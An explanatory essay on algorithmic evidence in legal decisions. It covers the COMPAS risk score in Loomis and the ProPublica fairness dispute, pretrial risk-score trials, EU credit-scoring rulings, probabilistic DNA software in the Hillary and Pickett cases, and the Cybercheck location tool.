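Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included an assessment from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis's ratings were high on all three scales, which cover reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

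The judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he could not check whether the score was accurate because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs each factor. The justices replied that he had seen the same report as the judge and could have corrected any mistake in it. The report contained the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, including 12 earlier arrests.

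That reply covers the inputs but not the formula. If COMPAS counted Loomis's arrests twice or compared him with the wrong population, checking his answers would not reveal the error. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test, but the justices did not consider this because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. A judge choosing a prison sentence could therefore see a score without anyone first having to show that the method behind it was reliable. The families in the Bendectin case had to show this about their experts' methods before a jury could hear them.

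The evidence on COMPAS was mixed. A New York study found that its general scale was 71% accurate. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 report found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own offenders.

### Permission with warnings

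The justices ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence.

Any sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score must carry written warnings:

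- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it in Wisconsin.
- Its makers developed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

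None of these warnings includes an error rate, so a judge who reads all five still does not know how many people with a high score go on to reoffend. The second warning is less informative than it looks, because every probability about a person, including the chance that a shadow on a lung is cancer, comes from a group of similar people. The justices also accepted a stronger objection, that sentencing has purposes a forecast cannot serve. The risk of a future crime does not affect how much punishment someone deserves for the last one, so in *Daubert*'s language the score does not "fit" that question.

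The limits are hard to apply consistently. The justices said that a judge may use the score to divert low-risk offenders from prison. But this means a high score can send someone to prison by removing the chance of diversion. The law professor Christopher Slobogin made a similar point in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, saying that, other things being equal, a high score will make a person much less likely to avoid prison.

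Loomis lost because Judge Horne said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and that the score only reinforced what Loomis's history suggested. The justices concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". But COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so a judge who treats the score as confirmation of that history counts the same arrests twice. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a study in which a model predicted later arrests as well as COMPAS did using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests, all of which Judge Horne already knew in Loomis's case.

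Abrahamson also criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe when they did not understand how COMPAS worked. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider the score but may not rely on it. The only evidence of whether a judge considered a score or relied on it is usually the judge's own account.

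### Two true claims about COMPAS

Seven weeks before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new offences. They could follow 7,214 people for two years. They counted a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

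The false positive rate in the table is the percentage of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged. It equals 100% minus the specificity.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

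ProPublica emphasised that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been flagged as higher risk. Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally predictive for both groups, since about six in ten flagged defendants of either race reoffended.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. Suppose a share p of a group will reoffend. The true flags are p × sensitivity, as a share of the whole group. If the positive predictive value (PPV) is 60%, there are 40 false flags for every 60 true ones, so the false flags are the true flags × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the share of people who will not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

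false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The next table shows this for two imaginary groups whose PPV and sensitivity are both 60%.

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| True flags | 300 | 180 |
| False flags | 200 | 120 |
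| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The Broward figures fit the formula, which also shows how much of the gap in false positive rates comes from base rates. If white defendants had had the same PPV and sensitivity as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. The difference in base rates explains roughly 15 to 17 points of the 21-point gap, depending on which group's PPV and sensitivity one uses for both.

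Northpointe could not have fixed this by adjusting the formula. Suppose it had given both imaginary groups a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 30%. A flag would then be right 67% of the time in the group with the higher base rate and 46% of the time in the other. A judge who read scores the same way for everyone would overestimate the risk of flagged people in the second group. Only equal base rates or a score with no false positives would remove the conflict.

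Which measure matters more depends on what happens to flagged people. A judge who wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend needs the PPV. Someone who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate. If Broward's judges had jailed every flagged person for 30 days and released everyone else, Black defendants who were not going to reoffend would have spent an average of 13 days in jail, and white defendants 7. If a flag had led to a place in a drug treatment programme instead, the reoffenders whom COMPAS missed would have lost out. COMPAS missed 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black ones. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and the choice between these measures seems to be social and ethical too.

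The dispute about race drew attention away from how little a judge can learn from the score about any defendant. Across all defendants, a medium or high score had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, roughly the same as an alert from Epic's first sepsis model. On the violent reoffending scale, which Loomis's judge also saw, only 20% of the people flagged went on to commit a violent offence.

ProPublica's figures probably overstate how reliably a COMPAS flag predicted reoffending. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had kept some reoffenders in the data whom they should have removed under a date cutoff, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it lowers the share of flagged defendants who reoffended from 61% to about 52%.

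### Arrests as ground truth

The base rates are open to question because the records show arrests and charges, not crimes. Suppose half the people in each of two groups commit another offence, but police catch 80% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other. The records will show base rates of 40% and 25%. A score fitted to those records will rate the first group as riskier, and a test against the same records will appear to confirm this. ProPublica quotes researchers who raised this possibility about a different risk score. Training a tool on lengths of stay that an insurer has cut short creates the same problem.

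Nobody can tell from the Broward data how much of the 12-point difference in base rates reflects policing. The formula holds either way, so if the base rates are distorted, a score can have equal measured predictive value and still pass the distortion on to the people it flags.

### How often judges follow the score

The Wisconsin justices worried that judges would give scores too much weight, but judges elsewhere have often disregarded them. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges release lower-risk defendants without money bail, a deposit defendants must pay to get out of jail. Albright explains that judges had already received risk predictions before then, but without recommendations. Comparing defendants with similar scores before and after the change can therefore separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the predictions.

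According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. The median judge granted release without money bail to just 37% of these defendants, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Virginia used a risk score to identify offenders whom judges could divert from prison. If judges had followed it, the number diverted could have risen by up to 25%, but the diversion rate went from 34% to 33%.

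Judges also differ widely in how much weight they give risk scores. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release a defendant less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

One likely reason is that judges have to defend their decisions in public. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how criminal court judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of pretrial scores. A judge who releases a defendant who then hurts someone may read about it in the newspaper, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

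### Outcomes that nobody observes

It is hard to say whether judges are right to override a score, because researchers can see what released people do but not what jailed people would have done. Suppose 100 defendants have high scores, judges release 40 of them, and 12 of those commit new offences, a rate of 30%. If judges had released all 100, the rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 72%, depending on how many of the other 60 reoffended. The 30% figure would be a fair estimate for the whole group only if judges had ignored everything that predicts reoffending, but they try to release the people least likely to reoffend.

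Some researchers address this by comparing strict and lenient judges. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, both kinds of judge see similar defendants, and the behavior of the extra people a lenient judge releases shows how some of the strict judge's detainees would have behaved. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used this approach in 2023 and found that most judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Researchers can't use the method to assess defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

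*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a randomised trial instead. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decide soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no deposit. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses nine factors covering age and criminal history but not race or gender. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond. The researchers calculated a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only a random half.

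The randomisation solves much of the missing-outcome problem. Some unknown share of defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, that share should be the same in both groups. The share who faced cash bail unnecessarily is the unknown share minus the share who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, which researchers can measure. The unknown share therefore cancels out when they subtract one group's result from the other's. If 70% of defendants in one group got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, against 68% in the other, the rate of unnecessary cash bail was two percentage points lower in the first group.

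| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge followed or matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Recommendation was cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Recommendation was signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge chose cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendation changed the judge's choice in about one case in eighteen but did not make decisions more accurate, and the overall use of cash bail stayed almost the same. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, with some signs that the scores led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky.

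The researchers also asked what would have happened if the recommendations had replaced the judge. The trial had no such group, but replacing the judge would change nothing where the judge and the recommendation agreed, and the outcome is on record where the judge chose a signature bond against the recommendation. In the group without recommendations, the missing outcome therefore matters in only 89 of 943 cases. This allowed the researchers to set limits on the answer, and they found that the recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime. The recommendations would have led to cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though any model in a 2024 paper is now old.

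In Dane County, judges were mostly sensible to override the score, unlike the dermatologists, who habitually ignored good advice. This fits poorly with the findings of Angelova and her colleagues, and the results probably depend a lot on the local score and judges. A low rate of agreement with the score cannot show whether judges are stubborn or well informed.

The result also depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. The comparison of misclassification rates counts an unnecessary bail demand and a missed offence equally. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Even among Broward's defendants with low scores, 31% reoffended, or one for every 2.2 who did not. At a ratio of 2.6, a court should therefore have treated every defendant in the county as high risk. A ratio that makes sense for violent crime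 would justify jailing people to prevent petty theft if it were applied to all offences.

*Triage Score* (2026), which uses data from a newer randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah, points out that "release" in such data refers to the judge's decision. A defendant who stays in jail because of another case will therefore look like someone who was released and behaved well.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This partly supports the Wisconsin justices' view that a judge can consider a score without being controlled by it, although an average can hide cases in which the score was decisive.

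### When a credit score is the decision

Lenders appear to follow risk scores far more closely than judges do. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, considered the legal consequences of lenders' reliance on scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German company that calculated the score.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It refused to list the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its clients made the decisions.

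The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. SCHUFA argued, much as UnitedHealth did, that it only supplied a prediction, but the judges rejected this defence. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The judges held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself the automated decision.

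The court's main reason for treating the score itself as a decision was that OQ would otherwise have had a right to an explanation but no way to get one. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Such a score is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a national law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The safeguards in such a law must include the right to have a human intervene and to challenge the result, as well as appropriate statistical methods and measures to minimise errors. The requirements on methods and errors come closer to a standard of reliability than anything in the Wisconsin warnings. The German court doubted that German law qualified, because it regulated how companies use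 scores but not how they create them.

Unlike the Wisconsin rule, which depends on what a judge says about a score's influence, the European test depends on how decision-makers use the score, which is measurable. One way to measure it is to compare applicants just above a lender's cut-off with those just below it, who should be almost identical in other respects. If approvals fall from 90% to 5% at the cut-off, the score determines the decision, even if a person signs the letter. By the same reasoning, a Kentucky score did not determine decisions, because the median judge overrode it two-thirds of the time. The CJEU did not set a percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score, so national courts will have to set one.

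The test measures how much a score influences the decision, not whether the score is accurate. A bank could escape it by having staff overrule a third of the low scores, even if they chose which ones carelessly. And when almost every bank follows a score, the score may be accurate enough to justify that. In such a case, the ruling gives the person scored a set of rights, one of which the CJEU had to define fourteen months later.

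### An explanation that a person can use

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The score the company had disclosed to her showed very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

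The Vienna court that had to enforce the order appointed an expert, whose list of what CK would need included her data, the mathematical formula and the value the company had given her for each factor. To let her verify this, the company would also have to provide other scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and the six months after hers.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because most people could not understand them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a company might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

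Such an explanation can help someone correct a mistake or challenge a refusal, but it does not show that the score is reliable. CK could learn that a longer stay at her address would have helped without learning whether people who move often are less likely to pay their phone bills. For that she would need the same evidence as the judge in Loomis's case, a test of the scores against what people later did. Here too, some outcomes would be missing, because nobody knows whether a rejected customer would have paid.

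Somebody also has to check that the company's explanation is true, as CK's case shows. The CJEU's ruling on trade secrets makes this possible. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country may not decide the matter in advance. A court that has the formula can have an expert change one input and check whether the score changes as the company said it would.

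Under that rule, Northpointe would have had to show the COMPAS formula to the Wisconsin judges, even if Loomis never saw it. The GDPR does not cover criminal sentencing, so a European defendant could not invoke the judgment directly. But the procedure would work just as well in criminal cases, and defendants in American criminal trials have similarly demanded the source code of DNA analysis software.

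## DNA software and location reports in criminal trials

Crime laboratories use software to work out who contributed to a mixed DNA sample, and prosecutors have presented the results in murder trials. Some prosecutors have also relied on Cybercheck, a product whose maker claims it can place a suspect at a crime scene using only public data. Defendants have demanded the source code in both kinds of case. Laboratories can test DNA software on mixtures whose contributors they already know, but outside experts have not been able to establish how Cybercheck reaches its conclusions.

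### How the software reads a mixture

Crime laboratories examine about twenty sites in the genome where a short sequence of DNA repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone inherits two versions of each site, called alleles, one from each parent, and might have 12 repeats in one and 14 in the other. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, and a machine then plots a peak for each allele it detects. More DNA gives a taller peak.

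An analyst can read one person's alleles directly from a good plot, but in a mixture the peaks overlap. The copying process also creates small false peaks, called stutter, next to real ones. If one person left ten times as much DNA as another, the smaller contributor's peaks can look just like the larger contributor's stutter. When there is little DNA, a real allele may leave no visible peak (drop-out), or a stray fragment may add one (drop-in).

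TrueAllele, from the American company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, developed in New Zealand and Australia, both model the whole pattern of peaks:

1. The analyst chooses how many people to assume.
2. The program proposes a pair of alleles for each person at each site, and an amount of DNA that each person left.
3. It calculates the peaks that this proposal would produce, including stutter, and scores how well they match the real ones.
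4. It repeats this many thousands of times, changing the proposal slightly and spending most of its time on proposals that fit well. This gives every combination of alleles a weight.

The program then compares these weights with the suspect's alleles to calculate a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the peaks if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the peaks if an unknown, unrelated person contributed instead

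In an invented example at a single site, the victim's alleles are 12 and 14, which give two tall peaks, and there is one small peak at 16. The suspect's alleles are 16 and 18, so if he contributed, his 18 must have dropped out.

| Second contributor's alleles | Share of the population | Probability of the observed peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 with 12 or 14, hidden under the victim's peaks | 8% | 0.8 |
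| 16 and 16 | 1% | 0.4 |
| 16 and some other allele, which dropped out | 10% | 0.1 |
| No 16 | 81% | about 0 |

If an unknown person contributed, the probability of the peaks is 0.08 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.078. If the suspect contributed, it is 0.1. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so this site is only very weak evidence against him, even though his 16 allele matches.

The result is sensitive to the settings. If the program set the probability in the third row to 0.4 and kept the others the same, the likelihood ratio would be 3.7. Because the program treats sites as independent, it multiplies their ratios. Ten sites like this one would give a combined ratio of about 12 with the original setting and nearly 500,000 with the new one.

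### From a match to guilt

As with a face recognition match, the probability that a suspect left the DNA depends partly on how many other people could have left it. If any of five million people in a city could be the source, and nothing else points to the suspect, a likelihood ratio of one million means the probability that he left it is only about 17%. Interpreting that ratio as a one-in-a-million chance that he is innocent is a common mistake that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

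The likelihood ratio also assumes that the alternative suspect is unrelated to the defendant. It can be far lower if that suspect is the defendant's brother, because a full brother has at least a one-in-four chance of sharing both alleles at any site. The calculation doesn't allow for a laboratory swapping two samples.

Even knowing for certain whose DNA was found does not prove that the person committed a crime, since DNA can reach a surface through innocent contact. A man who once lived with a victim may have left DNA in the home for reasons unrelated to the death.

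### Two programs and one fingernail sample

Nick Hillary was tried for strangling 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in the boy's apartment in Potsdam, New York, in October 2011. Hillary had dated Garrett's mother and had briefly lived with the boy. Police collected dozens of DNA samples. The laboratory excluded Hillary from every sample it could compare except scrapings from the fingernails of Garrett's left hand, where it could neither include nor exclude him.

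The State Police laboratory had the scrapings analysed with TrueAllele, and the results were inconclusive. A grand jury still indicted Hillary in 2014. In November 2015 a district attorney helping with the case emailed John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, to ask for a statistical weight, and told him that seven alleles in the mixture were consistent with the defendant.

Each laboratory has to determine six STRmix settings by running samples with known contents on its own equipment. The State Police laboratory had done this for TrueAllele but not for STRmix, so Buckleton took values from other sources that he considered reliable. He acknowledged that this was only the "next best practice". He set the drop-in rate to zero. A higher rate would have helped Hillary by making stray DNA a more likely source of the matching peaks. Buckleton knew which answer the prosecution hoped for when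 he chose the values, though nothing suggests that he chose them to favour the prosecution.

In *The People of the State of New York v. Oral Nicholas Hillary* (2016), Judge Felix Catena of St. Lawrence County Court found that scientists generally accept STRmix, but he excluded its result. New York's test also requires the judge to decide whether the experts in the case carried out the accepted technique properly. Catena held that the prosecution could not show this without validation by the laboratory that produced the DNA data. The prosecution argued that the New Zealand institute running STRmix was accredited, but the institute's validation covered only data from its own laboratory.

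Catena also excluded an older statistic, the random match probability, which measures how common the visible alleles are. In the invented example, about 20% of people have a 16, so this method would give a ratio of 5 in the prosecution's favour and ignore the missing 18. Over ten such sites, the ratio would be almost 10 million. Buckleton testified that the statistic was unfair to Hillary, some of whose alleles were missing from the mixture, and that this weakness had motivated him to develop STRmix.

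Catena's ruling mentions the inconclusive TrueAllele result but does not treat it as grounds for exclusion. An inconclusive result does not rule out a match, and two programs can differ for ordinary reasons. For example, TrueAllele uses very small peaks that other methods discard. Still, anyone who had seen only the STRmix figure would have had too much confidence in it.

Catena acquitted Hillary on September 28, 2016. Cybergenetics and STRmix each interpreted the case in their own favor. Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) claims that STRmix gave inconsistent figures, and that using all the data showed that Hillary's DNA was not under the boy's fingernails. STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* stresses the finding that its method is generally accepted. The ruling supports STRmix on that point but does not establish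 whether Hillary's DNA was there.

### Tests on mixtures with known contributors

Nobody can look up the correct likelihood ratio for a crime sample, but a laboratory can test the program by running it on mixtures of DNA from known people and comparing the results with the profiles of the contributors and of thousands of non-contributors.

Such tests can also check whether the likelihood ratios are the right size, much as calibration does for probabilities. By definition, a result with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 is a thousand times rarer among non-contributors than among contributors, so on average at most one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. If a laboratory makes a million comparisons with non-contributors, about 10 at most should score above 100,000. If 50 do, the program is overstating the evidence. Confirming a ratio of a billion this way would take billions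 of comparisons, so the largest figures that juries hear rest partly on trust in the model.

In a review of forensic methods published shortly before Hillary's acquittal, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology considered the software a major improvement on judging complex mixtures by hand. But it found that published tests supported the software only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The Hillary hearing concerned mixtures with extreme ratios and very little DNA from the smaller contributor, which probably fell outside that range. The council also wanted independent studies, because the developers had done much of the testing themselves.

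Laboratories and developers responded with more tests. In 2018, Bright and colleagues, including STRmix's developers, pooled results from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three to six people. Likelihood ratios for true contributors fell towards 1 as their share of the DNA shrank, as they should in a cautious program. Cybergenetics published tests of TrueAllele on mixtures of DNA from up to ten people.

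In 2021, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published a draft of *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues). The draft concluded that there was not enough public data for an outsider to assess how reliable the methods are. Many laboratories had run validation tests but published only summaries. NIST received 63 sets of comments on the draft. The final version, published in December 2024, took account of newer studies but still concluded that too little detail was public to judge how far one can trust a specific likelihood ratio from a complex mixture. *Summarized Information from Publicly Accessible Validation Studies, Proficiency Testing Results* (Butler, 2024) collected the available data.

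NIST's main point is that test results apply only to samples like those tested. A laboratory with 500 good results on two-person mixtures has learned little about how the software performs on a smear from a door handle that five people touched. The same requirement of "fit" applies to medical software. The relevant conditions are the number of people, how much DNA each left, how degraded it is and how many alleles they share. Testing is most limited for samples that are difficult in several of these ways, such as those with a trace of DNA from each of four or five people, especially if some of them are related.

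A particular weakness is that the analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to the mixture. Six different peaks at one site need at least three contributors, but four people who share alleles can produce the same six. In a 2005 simulation that used the 13 sites then standard, Paoletti and colleagues found that counting peaks would make about three-quarters of four-person mixtures look like mixtures of two or three. Laboratories now test more sites, which reduces the problem. When NIST sent 108 laboratories a four-person mixture that looked like a two-person one, about 70% of them included a suspect whose DNA was not in it. Most were using older manual methods, but software can also give wrong results if it starts from the wrong number of people.

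### Access to the source code

Testing DNA software on known mixtures and reading its code can both reveal faults. In New Jersey, Corey Pickett's lawyers asked to read the code of TrueAllele. Prosecutors accused Pickett and another man of firing into a crowd, killing one person and injuring a 10-year-old girl. According to the Associated Press (2021), samples from two guns and a ski mask did not meet the criteria for traditional DNA analysis. Prosecutors sent them to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software linked Pickett to one of the guns and the mask.

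Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics, argued that the source code is a trade secret and that rivals could profit from it. He also argued that reading the code is unnecessary, since tests on known samples already show how well the program works. He added that it would be impractical, since an expert reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to finish all 170,000 lines. The company was willing to allow an inspection on strict terms. The defence expert could take only handwritten notes and would be liable for $1 million if proprietary material got out. The trial judge refused the defence's request for fuller access.

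The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It told trial judges to consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how a protective order could safeguard the company's property, and anything particular to the case. Applying these factors, the court ordered that Pickett's expert be given access to Cybergenetics' code, under a protective order, before the admissibility hearing. "Fundamental due process and fairness demand access," Judge Fasciale wrote, as quoted in Forensic's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

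A year later, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled the other way in *The People v. John Wakefield* (2022). It upheld a trial judge who had found TrueAllele generally accepted and had refused the defence access to the code. The outcomes differ partly because the questions did. Scientists can accept a method without any of them having read a particular company's implementation of it, whereas Pickett's lawyers wanted to know whether the implementation had mistakes.

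New York City's DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, is the best argument for letting defence experts examine the code. After a federal judge ordered the city to hand over the code in 2016, a defence expert found a function that left some data out of the calculation without informing the analyst. This had not become public during years of laboratory use. Perlin is also partly right, because an expert could read every line of a program without learning whether its assumptions about stutter match real DNA. Testing the program on known mixtures is a better way to find that kind of error, while code review is better for finding faults that only unusual samples trigger. Defence experts would also benefit from a working copy of the program, so that they could try samples resembling the one in dispute.

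### What Cybercheck claims to do

Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold Cybercheck to American police for as little as $309 a case. An investigator typed in basic facts about a crime, and according to the company, more than 700 algorithms then searched public data for a suspect's "cyber profile" (the email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers linked to that person) and worked out which wireless networks the profile had interacted with at a given time. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified in November 2022 that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches, and that no human took part between the request and the report. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) identified 13 cases in which prosecutors had meant to use the reports at trial.

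Each report came with an accuracy figure, such as 93.13% in a murder case in Akron, Ohio, and 97.25% in one in Texas. Mosher also testified that only one of about 2,900 searches for people's locations since January 2021 had turned out wrong. If the accuracy figures were probabilities and those two were typical, between 80 and 200 of the searches should have been wrong. The figures may measure something else, but Mosher has testified that Cybercheck does not record how it calculates them.

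There is also doubt about whether the method is possible. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization where Mosher took more than a dozen courses, reviewed the reports for Wired. Lee said that to know when a phone contacted a particular wireless network, an analyst has to intercept the signal or get into the device or the network's logs. None of that data is public.

Police who checked Cybercheck's reports against other sources often found them wrong. An email provider told Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation that an address Cybercheck had linked to a suspect had never existed. In Aurora, Colorado, detectives visited the home where a suspect's profile had supposedly contacted a router. The resident had lived there for more than twenty years and had never owned a router by that name. A Mississippi analyst called Cybercheck's information about a missing child "completely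 false".

Cybercheck was sometimes right. It placed an abducted girl and her mother in Oregon, and police later learned that they had lived there. But the report contained no supporting evidence, so police could not use it to get a search warrant. Aurora's police described the tool as useful in two of five cases, neither of which had led to an arrest. No one can calculate an error rate from these examples because agencies did not check the reports systematically.

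### Two reports on Phillip Mendoza

In the Akron case, a defence lawyer examined a location report closely. In August 2020, gunmen shot at a family in a driveway and killed a 20-month-old boy, Tyree Halsell. Detectives suspected Phillip Mendoza, but phone records and Google location data did not place him at the scene. Two years later, a Cybercheck report placed him there.

Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that someone at the police department had apparently typed the wrong date. The report placed Mendoza at the address on August 20, but the shooting was on August 2. The company later produced a second report with the correct date. Everything else was the same, including the wireless devices, the time of day and the 93.13% rating.

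Global Intelligence stood by both reports, telling Wired that it is "not uncommon" to find the same profile and device at a location on another date. People do return to places, but exactly the same times, devices and rating are much easier to explain if the date didn't affect the output. In that case, the report would have been the same whether or not Mendoza was there on August 2, so its likelihood ratio would be 1, regardless of the percentage the company printed on it.

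Malarcik wanted the records behind the reports, but there were none. Mosher had testified that Cybercheck keeps only what appears in the report because the rest would take up zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). He thought it did not need to keep more because a skilled investigator could find the same results in public sources. Mosher had described a million lines of code, but Malarcik told Wired that experts in another case had seen only a couple of hundred, for searching public websites. Mosher and the company did not answer Wired's questions about this.

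Summit County prosecutors dropped Mosher's evidence two days before a hearing on whether it met the *Daubert* standard. They then withdrew reports in three other cases, involving four men accused of murder. Brad Gessner, the office's chief counsel, said Cybercheck had matched what detectives found in the cases that went to trial. That is weak support for its reliability, because investigators supplied the case details beforehand, and in Mendoza's case they had asked whether the system could find him at the scene.

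### Disputed testimony and the courts' response

Mosher's own testimony was also challenged. He told a court in Boulder, Colorado, that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases about child sexual abuse material. Canadian prosecutors wrote that he had never been called in one case, in which the defendant, a relative of his, had pleaded guilty, and that nobody had been charged in the other. The company told Wired that Mosher had felt obliged to mention all his court involvement, including statements to investigators, and that other prosecutors saw a "lost-in-translation issue". In April 2024, defence lawyers in an Akron robbery case accused Mosher of lying under oath, according to an NBC News report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The county sheriff's office confirmed that autumn that it was investigating.

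Several Ohio judges excluded Cybercheck evidence because the company would not hand over its software, without settling whether the tool works. In September 2024 the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed two of those orders. In *State v. Carr* (2024), the trial judge had given prosecutors 48 hours to produce material they did not possess, then barred the evidence. The appeals judges said that the law requires the mildest adequate sanction, and that nobody had tried a subpoena, a delay or a *Daubert* hearing. Mosher had offered defence experts in another case several days with him to see how the algorithms worked, but refused to "blindly send" the software, even under a protective order. The appeals judges did not decide whether a tool sold only to police is in effect part of the state, which would oblige prosecutors to obtain its data.

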